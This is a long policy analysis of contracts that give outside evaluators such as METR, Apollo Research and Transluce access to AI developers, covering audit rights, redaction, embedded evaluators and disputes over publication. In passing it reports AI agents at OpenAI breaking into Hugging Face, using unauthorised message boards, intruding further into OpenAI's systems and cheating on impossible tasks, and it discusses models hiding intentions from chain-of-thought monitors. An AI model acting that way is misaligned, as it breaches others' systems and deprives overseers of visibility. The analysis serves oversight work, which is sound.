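A firm's threat to withdraw its business works only if the developer would have trouble replacing that firm. A large cloud provider could make such a threat in the short term, because no developer can quickly move a huge training run to new data centres. The threat becomes weaker over a few years. In October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power. OpenAI has also planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity using Amazon's chips, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). If one provider demanded an audit, OpenAI could shift future work to another.

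The firm must also be willing to lose the sale. CoreWeave (2025) put the total value of its contracts with OpenAI at about $22.4 billion. The company would need a very strong reason to risk that amount over access to test logs, particularly if a competitor would supply OpenAI without asking for them. The GSA had less to lose financially than a cloud provider, but it still softened its clause after companies objected.

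Finally, the firm should not have a stake in the developer's success. Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI after the October 2025 agreement, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI while selling it computing power. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that suppliers and employees with large stakes in a startup's profits, whom it calls "superstakeholders", push AI companies towards profit even when ordinary shareholders' power has been limited. Its main example is Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023, when Microsoft's influence and employees' threats to leave helped overturn the board's decision to fire him.

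Microsoft's role in that dispute shows that a supplier can have a lot of leverage over a developer. Microsoft used its leverage to restore a chief executive, and there is no reason to expect it to use that leverage to delay a profitable model. A supplier that owns shares in a developer may still want to know about serious faults, since a disaster would hurt it too, but like any other shareholder it could lose money if the findings became public.

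No firm described here clearly meets all three conditions. An insurer or a bank may have no stake in the developer, but the developer can often find another insurer or bank. The EU's rules for financial firms partly solve this problem by requiring all of them to ask for audit rights when they buy technology for critical functions, so a developer that wants their business can't choose a bank that asks for less. A voluntary agreement among buyers could have a similar effect, but each member would be tempted to leave it for a better price, and competition law might limit what they could agree to.

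### Checking the test score through a contract

In the earlier example of a developer that publishes its model's score on a virology test, the cloud provider might have the tested checkpoint, the training data and the complete test logs on its machines. Under terms like those in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, the provider still couldn't open any of them for an auditor. Its billing records might show that the developer used thousands of chips that week, but not how many times it ran the test.

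A bank with a DORA audit right would have a better chance of obtaining the checkpoint identifiers. It could ask for the hash of the model it uses and the hash of the version the developer tested, and explain that it needs to know whether the published tests apply to its service. The developer would reveal very little by answering. The searchable training-data inventory would be much harder to get, for the same reasons that training is difficult to bring within the audit right.

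The bank might also have access to "logs", but these would probably record its own use of the model. An auditor needs the developer's evaluation logs, including those from discarded runs. The contract should name these separately, because a general promise of log access could give the auditor only the logs of the bank's use.

An insurer could ask for all three records before agreeing to cover claims about the model. It would have to write the request into its conditions for cover, appoint an auditor who could understand the records, and refuse to insure the model if the developer withheld them. The developer could then provide the records, find a less demanding insurer, or release the model without insurance.

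## Contracts for a single review or investigation

An evaluator can sign a contract directly with the developer instead of depending on a bank or an insurer. The simplest kind covers one piece of work, such as reviewing a report, testing a model or investigating an incident. The evaluator doesn't need shares and gets no vote, and the contract can name the exact records the evaluator may read. But the developer has to provide only what it agreed to, and access ends when the work is finished.

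Much of the public evidence about these contracts comes from METR, which usually publishes the terms along with its findings. It investigated the Hugging Face break-in and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports.

### What the parties have to agree

Before the work starts, the contract should settle:

- which claims or events the evaluator will examine, and who chose them
- which documents, datasets and models it will receive, and whether it can ask for more
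- which staff it may interview, and whether managers pick them
- how long it has, and what happens if important data arrive late
- what it must keep confidential
- who approves the final text, and whether the evaluator may disclose that the developer removed something.

A strict term in a contract can make a generous one much less useful. Ten thousand transcripts don't help much if the evaluator has two days to read them, and a developer risks little by giving full access to the evidence if the contract limits the review to a harmless question.

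### Why METR's first pilots were not audits

METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where it tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. After some confusion about its role, METR wrote that people should not regard this work as an audit of either model. It described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations.

METR gave three reasons. It had signed non-disclosure agreements, so it had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that its results would inform the decision to release a model. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. According to OpenAI's documentation, METR could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never had access to the final version, which could handle longer inputs and was better at solving problems. Both improvements related to weaknesses that had limited the earlier versions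 in METR's tests.

A few extra sentences in a contract could have dealt with the first two problems. The third was harder, because OpenAI would have had to give METR the finished model and let it do its own training before release.

### Documents, a checklist and one interview

METR had better terms by 2025, when Anthropic asked it to review a report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for possible future obligations under the company's safety policy.

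METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) took about ten weeks. According to the review, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, a draft review by an internal team, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a threshold for autonomous ability. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early checkpoint.

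METR then asked Anthropic to confirm ten assumptions. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a relevant ability. Another was that the company knew of no reason why the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, would look misleadingly innocent. Because Anthropic's answers were attestations, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic called for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. The interviews were still a very small check by the time of publication, because METR had spoken to only one person at a large company. That person said nothing substantially inconsistent with the answers.

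METR achieved more by asking a follow-up question. Anthropic had first told METR that training put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to leave bad intentions out of its written reasoning, where monitors look for them. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. Nothing in METR's account suggests that anyone lied, but an evaluator who could ask each question only once would have relied on the first answer.

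METR agreed that the risk was very low. It doubted one of the arguments for this, because it thought Opus 4 might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without writing them down. It also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much its models' effective computing power had grown. Between an earlier draft of the review and the final version, the number of significant issues fell from 6 to 3 and the number of minor issues from 17 to 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the objections. Anthropic checked the text for confidential information and changed nothing.

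### Disagreeing with the client in public

In its May 2026 review of another Anthropic report, METR objected to the evidence. That makes the review more informative than a favourable one, which can leave readers wondering whether the evaluator was too gentle.

Anthropic argued in February that Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Its main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several faults in the survey. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give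 the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero.

Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked only those five to clarify what they meant. One of them never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. With only Anthropic's evidence, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6, and because nobody had credibly reported the model automating an important field after months of public use. It could also draw on its March review of a sabotage report about the same model, for which it had received an unredacted copy (METR, 2026).

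Anthropic could have vetoed the May review, but it let METR publish and asked for no redactions. This is good evidence that an evaluator under contract can publicly criticise a developer's reasoning. It is weaker evidence that a developer would let an evaluator publish a finding that its model was dangerous, since METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk. Outsiders also can't see reviews that a company has blocked, but Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that this review was under way, so people would have noticed if it never appeared.

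The two organisations later disagreed about a more serious question, whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

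### Who has the last word on the text

METR said in May that it wanted to move away from general vetoes and let companies remove only sensitive information. It had already tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in an exercise covering 16 February to 16 March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the terms. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared non-public information about the model's abilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public details METR could disclose, but could not veto the public report.

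However, a company could leave silently at any time before it approved those details, so readers could not know whether another company had joined and withdrawn. METR mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

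In October, Anthropic could still veto or redact an outside review of its August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of that report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. METR had agreed to the work before Anthropic announced new terms for outside evaluators.

Redaction alone can still remove much of the important evidence. METR spent 11 weeks assessing how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk.

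Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). The argument is reasonable, but a developer hiding something embarrassing could make it too. METR at least had the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on them, so readers knew how much they had to take on trust.

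| METR's work | What the developer could do to the text | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage review, October 2025 | Check it before publication under a non-disclosure agreement | No changes by Anthropic |
| Automated R&D review, May 2026 | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| Four-company exercise, early 2026 | Withhold its own non-public details, but not veto the report | Loss of some supporting details |
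| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Loss of some technical details and quotations |
| Misalignment review, October 2026 | Redact or veto | No redactions |
| Research acceleration, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Loss of most of the key evidence |

### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face investigation shows how much the scope of a contract can matter. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that the parties reached their agreement on 29 July. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They had seven questions to answer:

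1. Which models took part in the attack, and did OpenAI use them internally, only test them, or intend to release them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
3. What were their main actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they take active steps to conceal what they were doing?
6. Did they collaborate significantly, and how?
7. Did the test itself, a set of hacking tasks called ExploitGym, contribute to their misbehaviour?

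OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The question was fair because ExploitGym estimated that 30–40% of its targets were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

OpenAI also chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July. These dates excluded the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May and their further intrusion into OpenAI's systems after 13 July. The parties agreed to leave out the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's investigation and planned repairs.

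Within those limits, OpenAI was forthcoming. The investigators received about 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems, but they could request more data. They also could not query the main model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and closed even to its own researchers. Shutting off access was a sensible precaution after a break-in, but it kept the investigators from testing what the model would do in similar situations.

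The original agreement allowed only two days on site. The researchers started with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, and noted in their drafts that the data had gaps. OpenAI invited them back for two-day visits on 5 and 15 August and provided a much broader set. They eventually reviewed about 1,300 transcripts.

Three people still could not read the material in six days, because many transcripts ran to millions of words or word fragments. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and did not notice some of the agents' errors for a while. In one case an agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR believes a human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but could not have finished in six days.

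OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though it agreed from the start that METR could describe the general scope and terms. The private report contained more than 100 direct extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. METR marked that removal and stated that every other important redaction was also noted in the text. METR admitted that its worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected its judgement during drafting and redaction, but it stood by its findings.

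On 28 July, the day before the agreement, METR set out what it wanted from such investigations, according to its *Updates*. The table compares that proposal, as described in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, with the terms METR got.

| | METR's July proposal | The August investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | No queries to the main model |
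| Transcripts | Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Staff | Interviews | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Training data | Automated searches for similar incidents, and ideally experiments that leave out parts of the data | Causes in training outside the agreed questions |
| Planned repairs | Judge whether they would fix the causes | Outside the agreed questions |
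| Time | Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

The investigators got much of what they needed to reconstruct the attack but little that would explain how training contributed to it. They could tell the public what the agents had done and how they had reasoned, but not whether OpenAI's fixes would prevent a similar attack. A customer deciding whether to trust OpenAI's next model would probably care more about the fixes.

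### The case for a narrow review

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, argued for narrow, purpose-built assessments in August 2025. With this approach, a developer can show an evaluator the records for one test without giving access to its whole business, so less can leak. It can hire a virologist for a virology question and a security specialist for a break-in, instead of looking for one firm that can judge everything. A short, specific assignment also costs less, and readers can more easily tell whether the evaluator answered the question.

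METR also acknowledged in July that a narrow first investigation could give the public basic facts while a full one continued. Its Hugging Face report appeared six weeks after the attack ended. If METR had insisted on every item in its proposal, OpenAI might have refused, or the public might still have been waiting months later.

These arguments justify a narrow review as a first step or as a check on a specific claim, but they don't justify treating it as an audit of the developer's safety practices. A company can truthfully announce that outside reviewers examined an incident, and many people won't read far enough to learn that the reviewers didn't examine the safeguards.

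### When the developer chooses the question

The main objection to these contracts is that the developer can choose questions it expects to answer well and decline the next review if it dislikes the last one. Even an honest evaluator may give the public a misleading picture if it never gets to examine the weakest part of the developer's work.

Developers have not always behaved this way. Anthropic kept working with METR after the critical May review, and two further reviews of its risk reports appeared that autumn. OpenAI accepted six questions close to METR's own and provided more data than it had planned. But both companies cooperated by choice, and METR's comments about protecting its relationships suggest that the risk of losing access influences an evaluator even without a threat.

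A public commitment can make it more awkward for a developer to refuse a review. Before the Hugging Face investigation began, OpenAI had announced that METR would help assess its models' behaviour during the incident, so it could not easily drop the plan unnoticed. But it had promised an assessment only of the models' behaviour, not of its own conduct. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review of a risk report, though it had not done so for the August 2026 report, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they could choose questions that managers would prefer to avoid.

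The contract could give the evaluator the right to add one question of its own and to list any questions the developer refused. METR's list of excluded topics in the Hugging Face report was useful because readers could see where the investigators had not looked. The parties could also agree to several reviews on fixed dates and require the developer to announce any early withdrawal. These terms would make it harder for a developer to avoid scrutiny quietly after signing, but it could still refuse to sign.

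### Checking one score under one contract

A contract for a single review could cover all three records needed to check a published virology score. The developer would provide the hashes of the tested and released checkpoints, let the evaluator search the training data for the test questions, and hand over the complete logs, including discarded runs. The contract should also let the evaluator ask follow-up questions and publish whether they confirmed the score, even if the developer redacts the details.

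None of METR's published reviews is a model for the whole arrangement. In the October 2025 review, METR relied on attestations and samples for much of what it wanted to know. The Hugging Face investigators received a large set of transcripts, but these came from an incident rather than from every run behind a published score, and their questions did not involve searching the training data.

A developer that is confident in its virology score has little reason to refuse a contract for a single review of that score. It could still keep the evaluator away from a cybersecurity score it is less sure of, and it would have no duty to invite anyone back when it releases its next model.

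## Contracts for evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI developer with continuing access to its staff and internal systems. As with a single review, a contract is the legal basis for this access, but the evaluator doesn't have to name every useful record before starting. An evaluator who is in the office when a training run goes wrong can ask about it the same day and find out which logs to read, while a reviewer who arrives two months later with a fixed list of questions may never learn that the run took place.

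In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe a model during training, follow decisions about how to build and release it, and talk to staff directly. Anthropic also acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### Resident examiners without the legal powers

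Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares its arrangement with banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks to spot risks before they harm the public. Like the examiners, the evaluators have a desk in the building, read internal reports and get to know the people who write them.

In the United States, a national bank examiner may by law inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the regulator can fine the bank or order it to change its practices. An evaluator embedded at an AI developer has only the rights in its contract. If the developer withheld a log, the evaluator could complain, and perhaps sue for breach of contract, but could not fine the developer or stop it from releasing a model.

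An evaluator may have an advantage over a bank examiner because it can negotiate the right to publish its findings, while an examiner's are generally confidential. The evaluator can't order the developer to do anything, so its influence depends largely on what customers, investors and governments learn from its reports. This makes the contract's publication clause about as important as its access clause.

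### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly and committing Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators. Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic in giving evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that he promised them "employee-like access" to internal systems.

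Anthropic and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the accord as a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary and commits signatories to less than Amodei and Altman had promised. A company could meet it by commissioning an ordinary review, without giving evaluators office space or access to its internal systems.

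This difference became important in November, when OpenAI announced its first embedded assessors and presented them as part of its commitments under the accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, on his site thezvi, Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

The accord does not commit Google, Meta or xAI to embedding evaluators either. Google and Meta did let outsiders study their internal models in the four-company exercise that METR ran early in 2026, but xAI did not take part.

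### The dispute over publication

Employee-level access is of limited use to the public if the company can block the evaluator's report. As recently as June 2026, OpenAI could block METR's report on its GPT-5.6 Sol model. OpenAI supplied the final checkpoint, a version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw chain of thought, but its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR (2026) wrote.

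In mid-October Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. A later Reuters story, published by Channel NewsAsia as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, explains that this was hard to settle because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, a new training method might make a model cheaper to run but also teach it to hide its reasoning. The method would be worth a lot of money to competitors, and it would also explain why the model is dangerous.

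On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow evaluators to interview staff privately, publish promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on their access. Private interviews matter because few employees will criticise a decision in front of the manager who made it. A report that appears after a model's release can't affect the decision to release it, so timing matters too.

The proposal allowed redactions as long as readers knew about them. METR followed this approach in its November assessment of Anthropic's research, using a table to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR found that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing what they hid. A right to talk about redactions is therefore less useful when even the subject of the missing passage is secret.

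### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Channel NewsAsia describes three tiers of outside evaluator:

- At the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.
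- At the second tier, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public.
- At the third tier, they also get access similar to an employee's. METR was the only evaluator at this tier when Anthropic made the announcement.

Six METR staff received company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic is encouraging its staff to do so, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. By contrast, METR had interviewed only one employee by the time it published the 2025 sabotage review.

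The evaluators may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture (the design of the network). Excluding customer data is easy to defend, because Anthropic's customers did not agree to let METR read their conversations. Excluding privileged material could cause the same trouble after a serious incident as it does for board observers.

The architecture exclusion may matter most for safety. Evaluators learn a lot from a model's chain of thought, but some designs could let a model do more of its reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read. An evaluator who doesn't know the design may trust the written reasoning too much. METR can still test whether that reasoning matches what the model does, so the exclusion makes this risk harder to assess but doesn't hide it completely.

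Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports on its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories that the parties defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, provided it doesn't reveal what was redacted. UA.News describes the three excluded subjects as the redaction categories, but Infobae and Channel NewsAsia describe them as limits on what METR may see. If METR never sees material on those subjects, Anthropic would rarely need to redact it, so the categories probably also cover other material, which would determine how narrow they are in practice.

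The headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) said that the company would not be able to silence the evaluators. That is right about METR's conclusions but goes too far about its evidence. METR's November assessment doesn't settle how Anthropic will use its new powers, because that assessment let Anthropic redact any non-public information. Anthropic co-founder McCandlish, who defended the redactions, said the work was separate from the embedded programme (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group says*, 2026). The assessment does show what deep access can achieve. METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report with other internal data, which an outsider with only the public version could not have done, and concluded that the public version understated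 how much the company's work was speeding up.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In its post, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company offered assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and conversations with researchers. Each assessor gets only what its agreed scope requires, so the four agreements differ a good deal.

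Six people will work inside OpenAI for four months under a pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, or the controls on either. OpenAI describes the task as testing four claims: that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

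Apollo will receive relevant code and datasets and will be able to query intermediate checkpoints. It will also see results from reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of post-training, including rewards and reasoning where available, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may also withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not merely because it is unfavourable.

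Apollo plans two public reports, one on training and one on tests, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because OpenAI dislikes the finding. Apollo can explain how each redaction affects its conclusions.

Apollo's contract also strictly limits what it can publish from informal conversations. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo over lunch that a team abandoned a training run because the model had started to deceive its testers. Apollo can publish this only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the report. It is fair to protect OpenAI from rumours and half-remembered conversations, but Apollo has to tell OpenAI what it has heard to request an attestation, and OpenAI may then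 be able to guess who said it.

OpenAI's agreement with METR covers much less than Anthropic's. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts during training and testing, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. METR sets its own priorities within those limits. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote, quoted by thezvi, that METR had proposed a broader survey of misalignment. The two organisations also provisionally agreed on a second assessment, which would test whether OpenAI's monitors can recognise bad behaviour, but they had not settled its scope.

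Staff from **Transluce**, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December. They will assess the tests that OpenAI uses after training to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms. Transluce will receive selected tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. It will also have access to a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can ask for more, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

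Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the text before publication and can ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also cannot publish anything about models used only inside OpenAI. This restriction could hide the most important results. If OpenAI kept a model in-house because it seemed dangerous, the public would not learn what Transluce had found, even though OpenAI's staff might be using the model every day.

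The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can bring it disputes over access or redactions. This is a real safeguard because the committee can halt a release. The arrangement also gives the committee information that doesn't come from OpenAI's managers.

OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.

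**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Its researchers will use their own platform to monitor and debug training runs. Their work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. thezvi compares this to contract work for OpenAI, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but its main job is to help OpenAI improve them, so it is unlikely to give an outside opinion on whether the company's safety claims are true.

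### The terms side by side

Apollo and Transluce have published the most about their terms, so they provide the best comparison with METR's agreement at Anthropic.

| Clause | Anthropic with METR | OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four claims about whether models subvert controls | The quality and coverage of alignment tests |
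| Records | Internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's risk teams | Selected checkpoints, code, data, rewards and monitoring records | Selected tests, transcripts, safety documents and models |
| Limits on access | No customer data, privileged material or architecture | Agreed models and periods; further limits for security, intellectual property or technical reasons | OpenAI's decision on each request for more |
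| Contact with staff | Employees free to share, outside the excluded subjects | Employees whom OpenAI has approved | Researchers who can provide context |
| Power to block publication | No veto | Conditions on using what employees say | Ban on results about internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, defined in advance | Confidential information, including supporting evidence | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
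| Comment on redactions | Whether METR thinks they were justified | How they affect the conclusions | Whether they meaningfully affected the conclusions |

The clearest difference in publication rights is in the rows on redaction. Anthropic and METR have to agree on the redaction categories before anyone knows what METR will find. OpenAI's wording is broader and covers almost anything interesting that an embedded evaluator is likely to learn, since most of it will be non-public. It helps that OpenAI can't redact Apollo's findings because they are unfavourable, but the same passage can be both embarrassing and commercially sensitive, and outsiders could not tell which was OpenAI's real reason for removing it.

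The evaluators also differ in what they may say about redactions. In its work at Anthropic, METR may publicly call a redaction unjustified. Under their published terms, Apollo and Transluce are guaranteed only the right to explain how redactions affect their conclusions. Readers would learn more if an evaluator could say that the company had no good reason to remove a passage, and a company that expects such criticism may redact less.

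### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the start of October, a few weeks after Altman's pledge, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR.

The three researchers say that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he was speaking too much to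 outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies doing.

OpenAI said the three researchers had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and called their conduct a significant breach of trust. It denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company also said the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation. In a public letter, the three had urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between them and its staff. OpenAI said it agreed with these recommendations.

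The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers shared, and it could have good reasons for keeping that private. A company has to be able to dismiss people who leak secrets, even if the recipient is a safety organisation. But "mishandling" could also mean that an employee answered an evaluator's question too fully.

The dismissals may discourage staff from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was justified. An employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't easily tell what is safe to say to Apollo or METR, and may decide to say very little. OpenAI could reduce this problem by giving staff written rules on what they may share with each evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who follows them. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR staff like colleagues, except on three named subjects, is much easier to follow.

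### Does OpenAI offer employee-level access?

Critics say the November agreements fall well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

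Transluce, one of the assessors, agrees about the level of access and describes its own as "not comparable" to an employee's. Balesni recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access during the week he left, and asking colleagues why the talks were necessary after Altman's promise. All three dismissed researchers consider the agreements a retreat from that promise.

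OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This is plausible because Apollo will see reward records and query an intermediate checkpoint, and many employees of an AI company probably never do either.

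The access OpenAI grants is therefore deep in places but usually narrower than an employee's. An employee can overhear a worrying remark, look up the project and ask the person responsible. Apollo can do this only if the remark concerns an agreed model and period and the person is on the list. The critics are right that this isn't employee-like access, but the agreements still improve on testing a finished model through a company's public service.

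The narrow scope is a particular problem for Apollo because some of the claims it is testing are very broad. One clear example would disprove the claim that models have never attempted subversion during internal use, but to confirm it, Apollo would need to know about every model and every period. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), published on 4 December, reports a similar concern from researchers at Nightingale, who said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding. If Apollo finds no subversion, it can responsibly say only that it found none in what it was able to examine.

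By the same standard, even Anthropic's arrangement is only "employee-like", since METR can't see the architecture. But METR can look into Anthropic's practices generally. thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four initial assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's work planned for 2027 would partly address this.

### Can six people examine a whole developer?

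In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed METR's access but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that the comparison with banking is unfavorable to Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established process. Employees also produce so many documents that a small team that is designing its own tests as well will leave a lot unread.

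The Hugging Face investigators received about 1.2 million entries from one message board. Reading them at one minute each would take 20,000 hours, or nearly two years for six people working full time. METR would use AI agents to search a collection that large, but it has found that such agents make mistakes that people have to catch.

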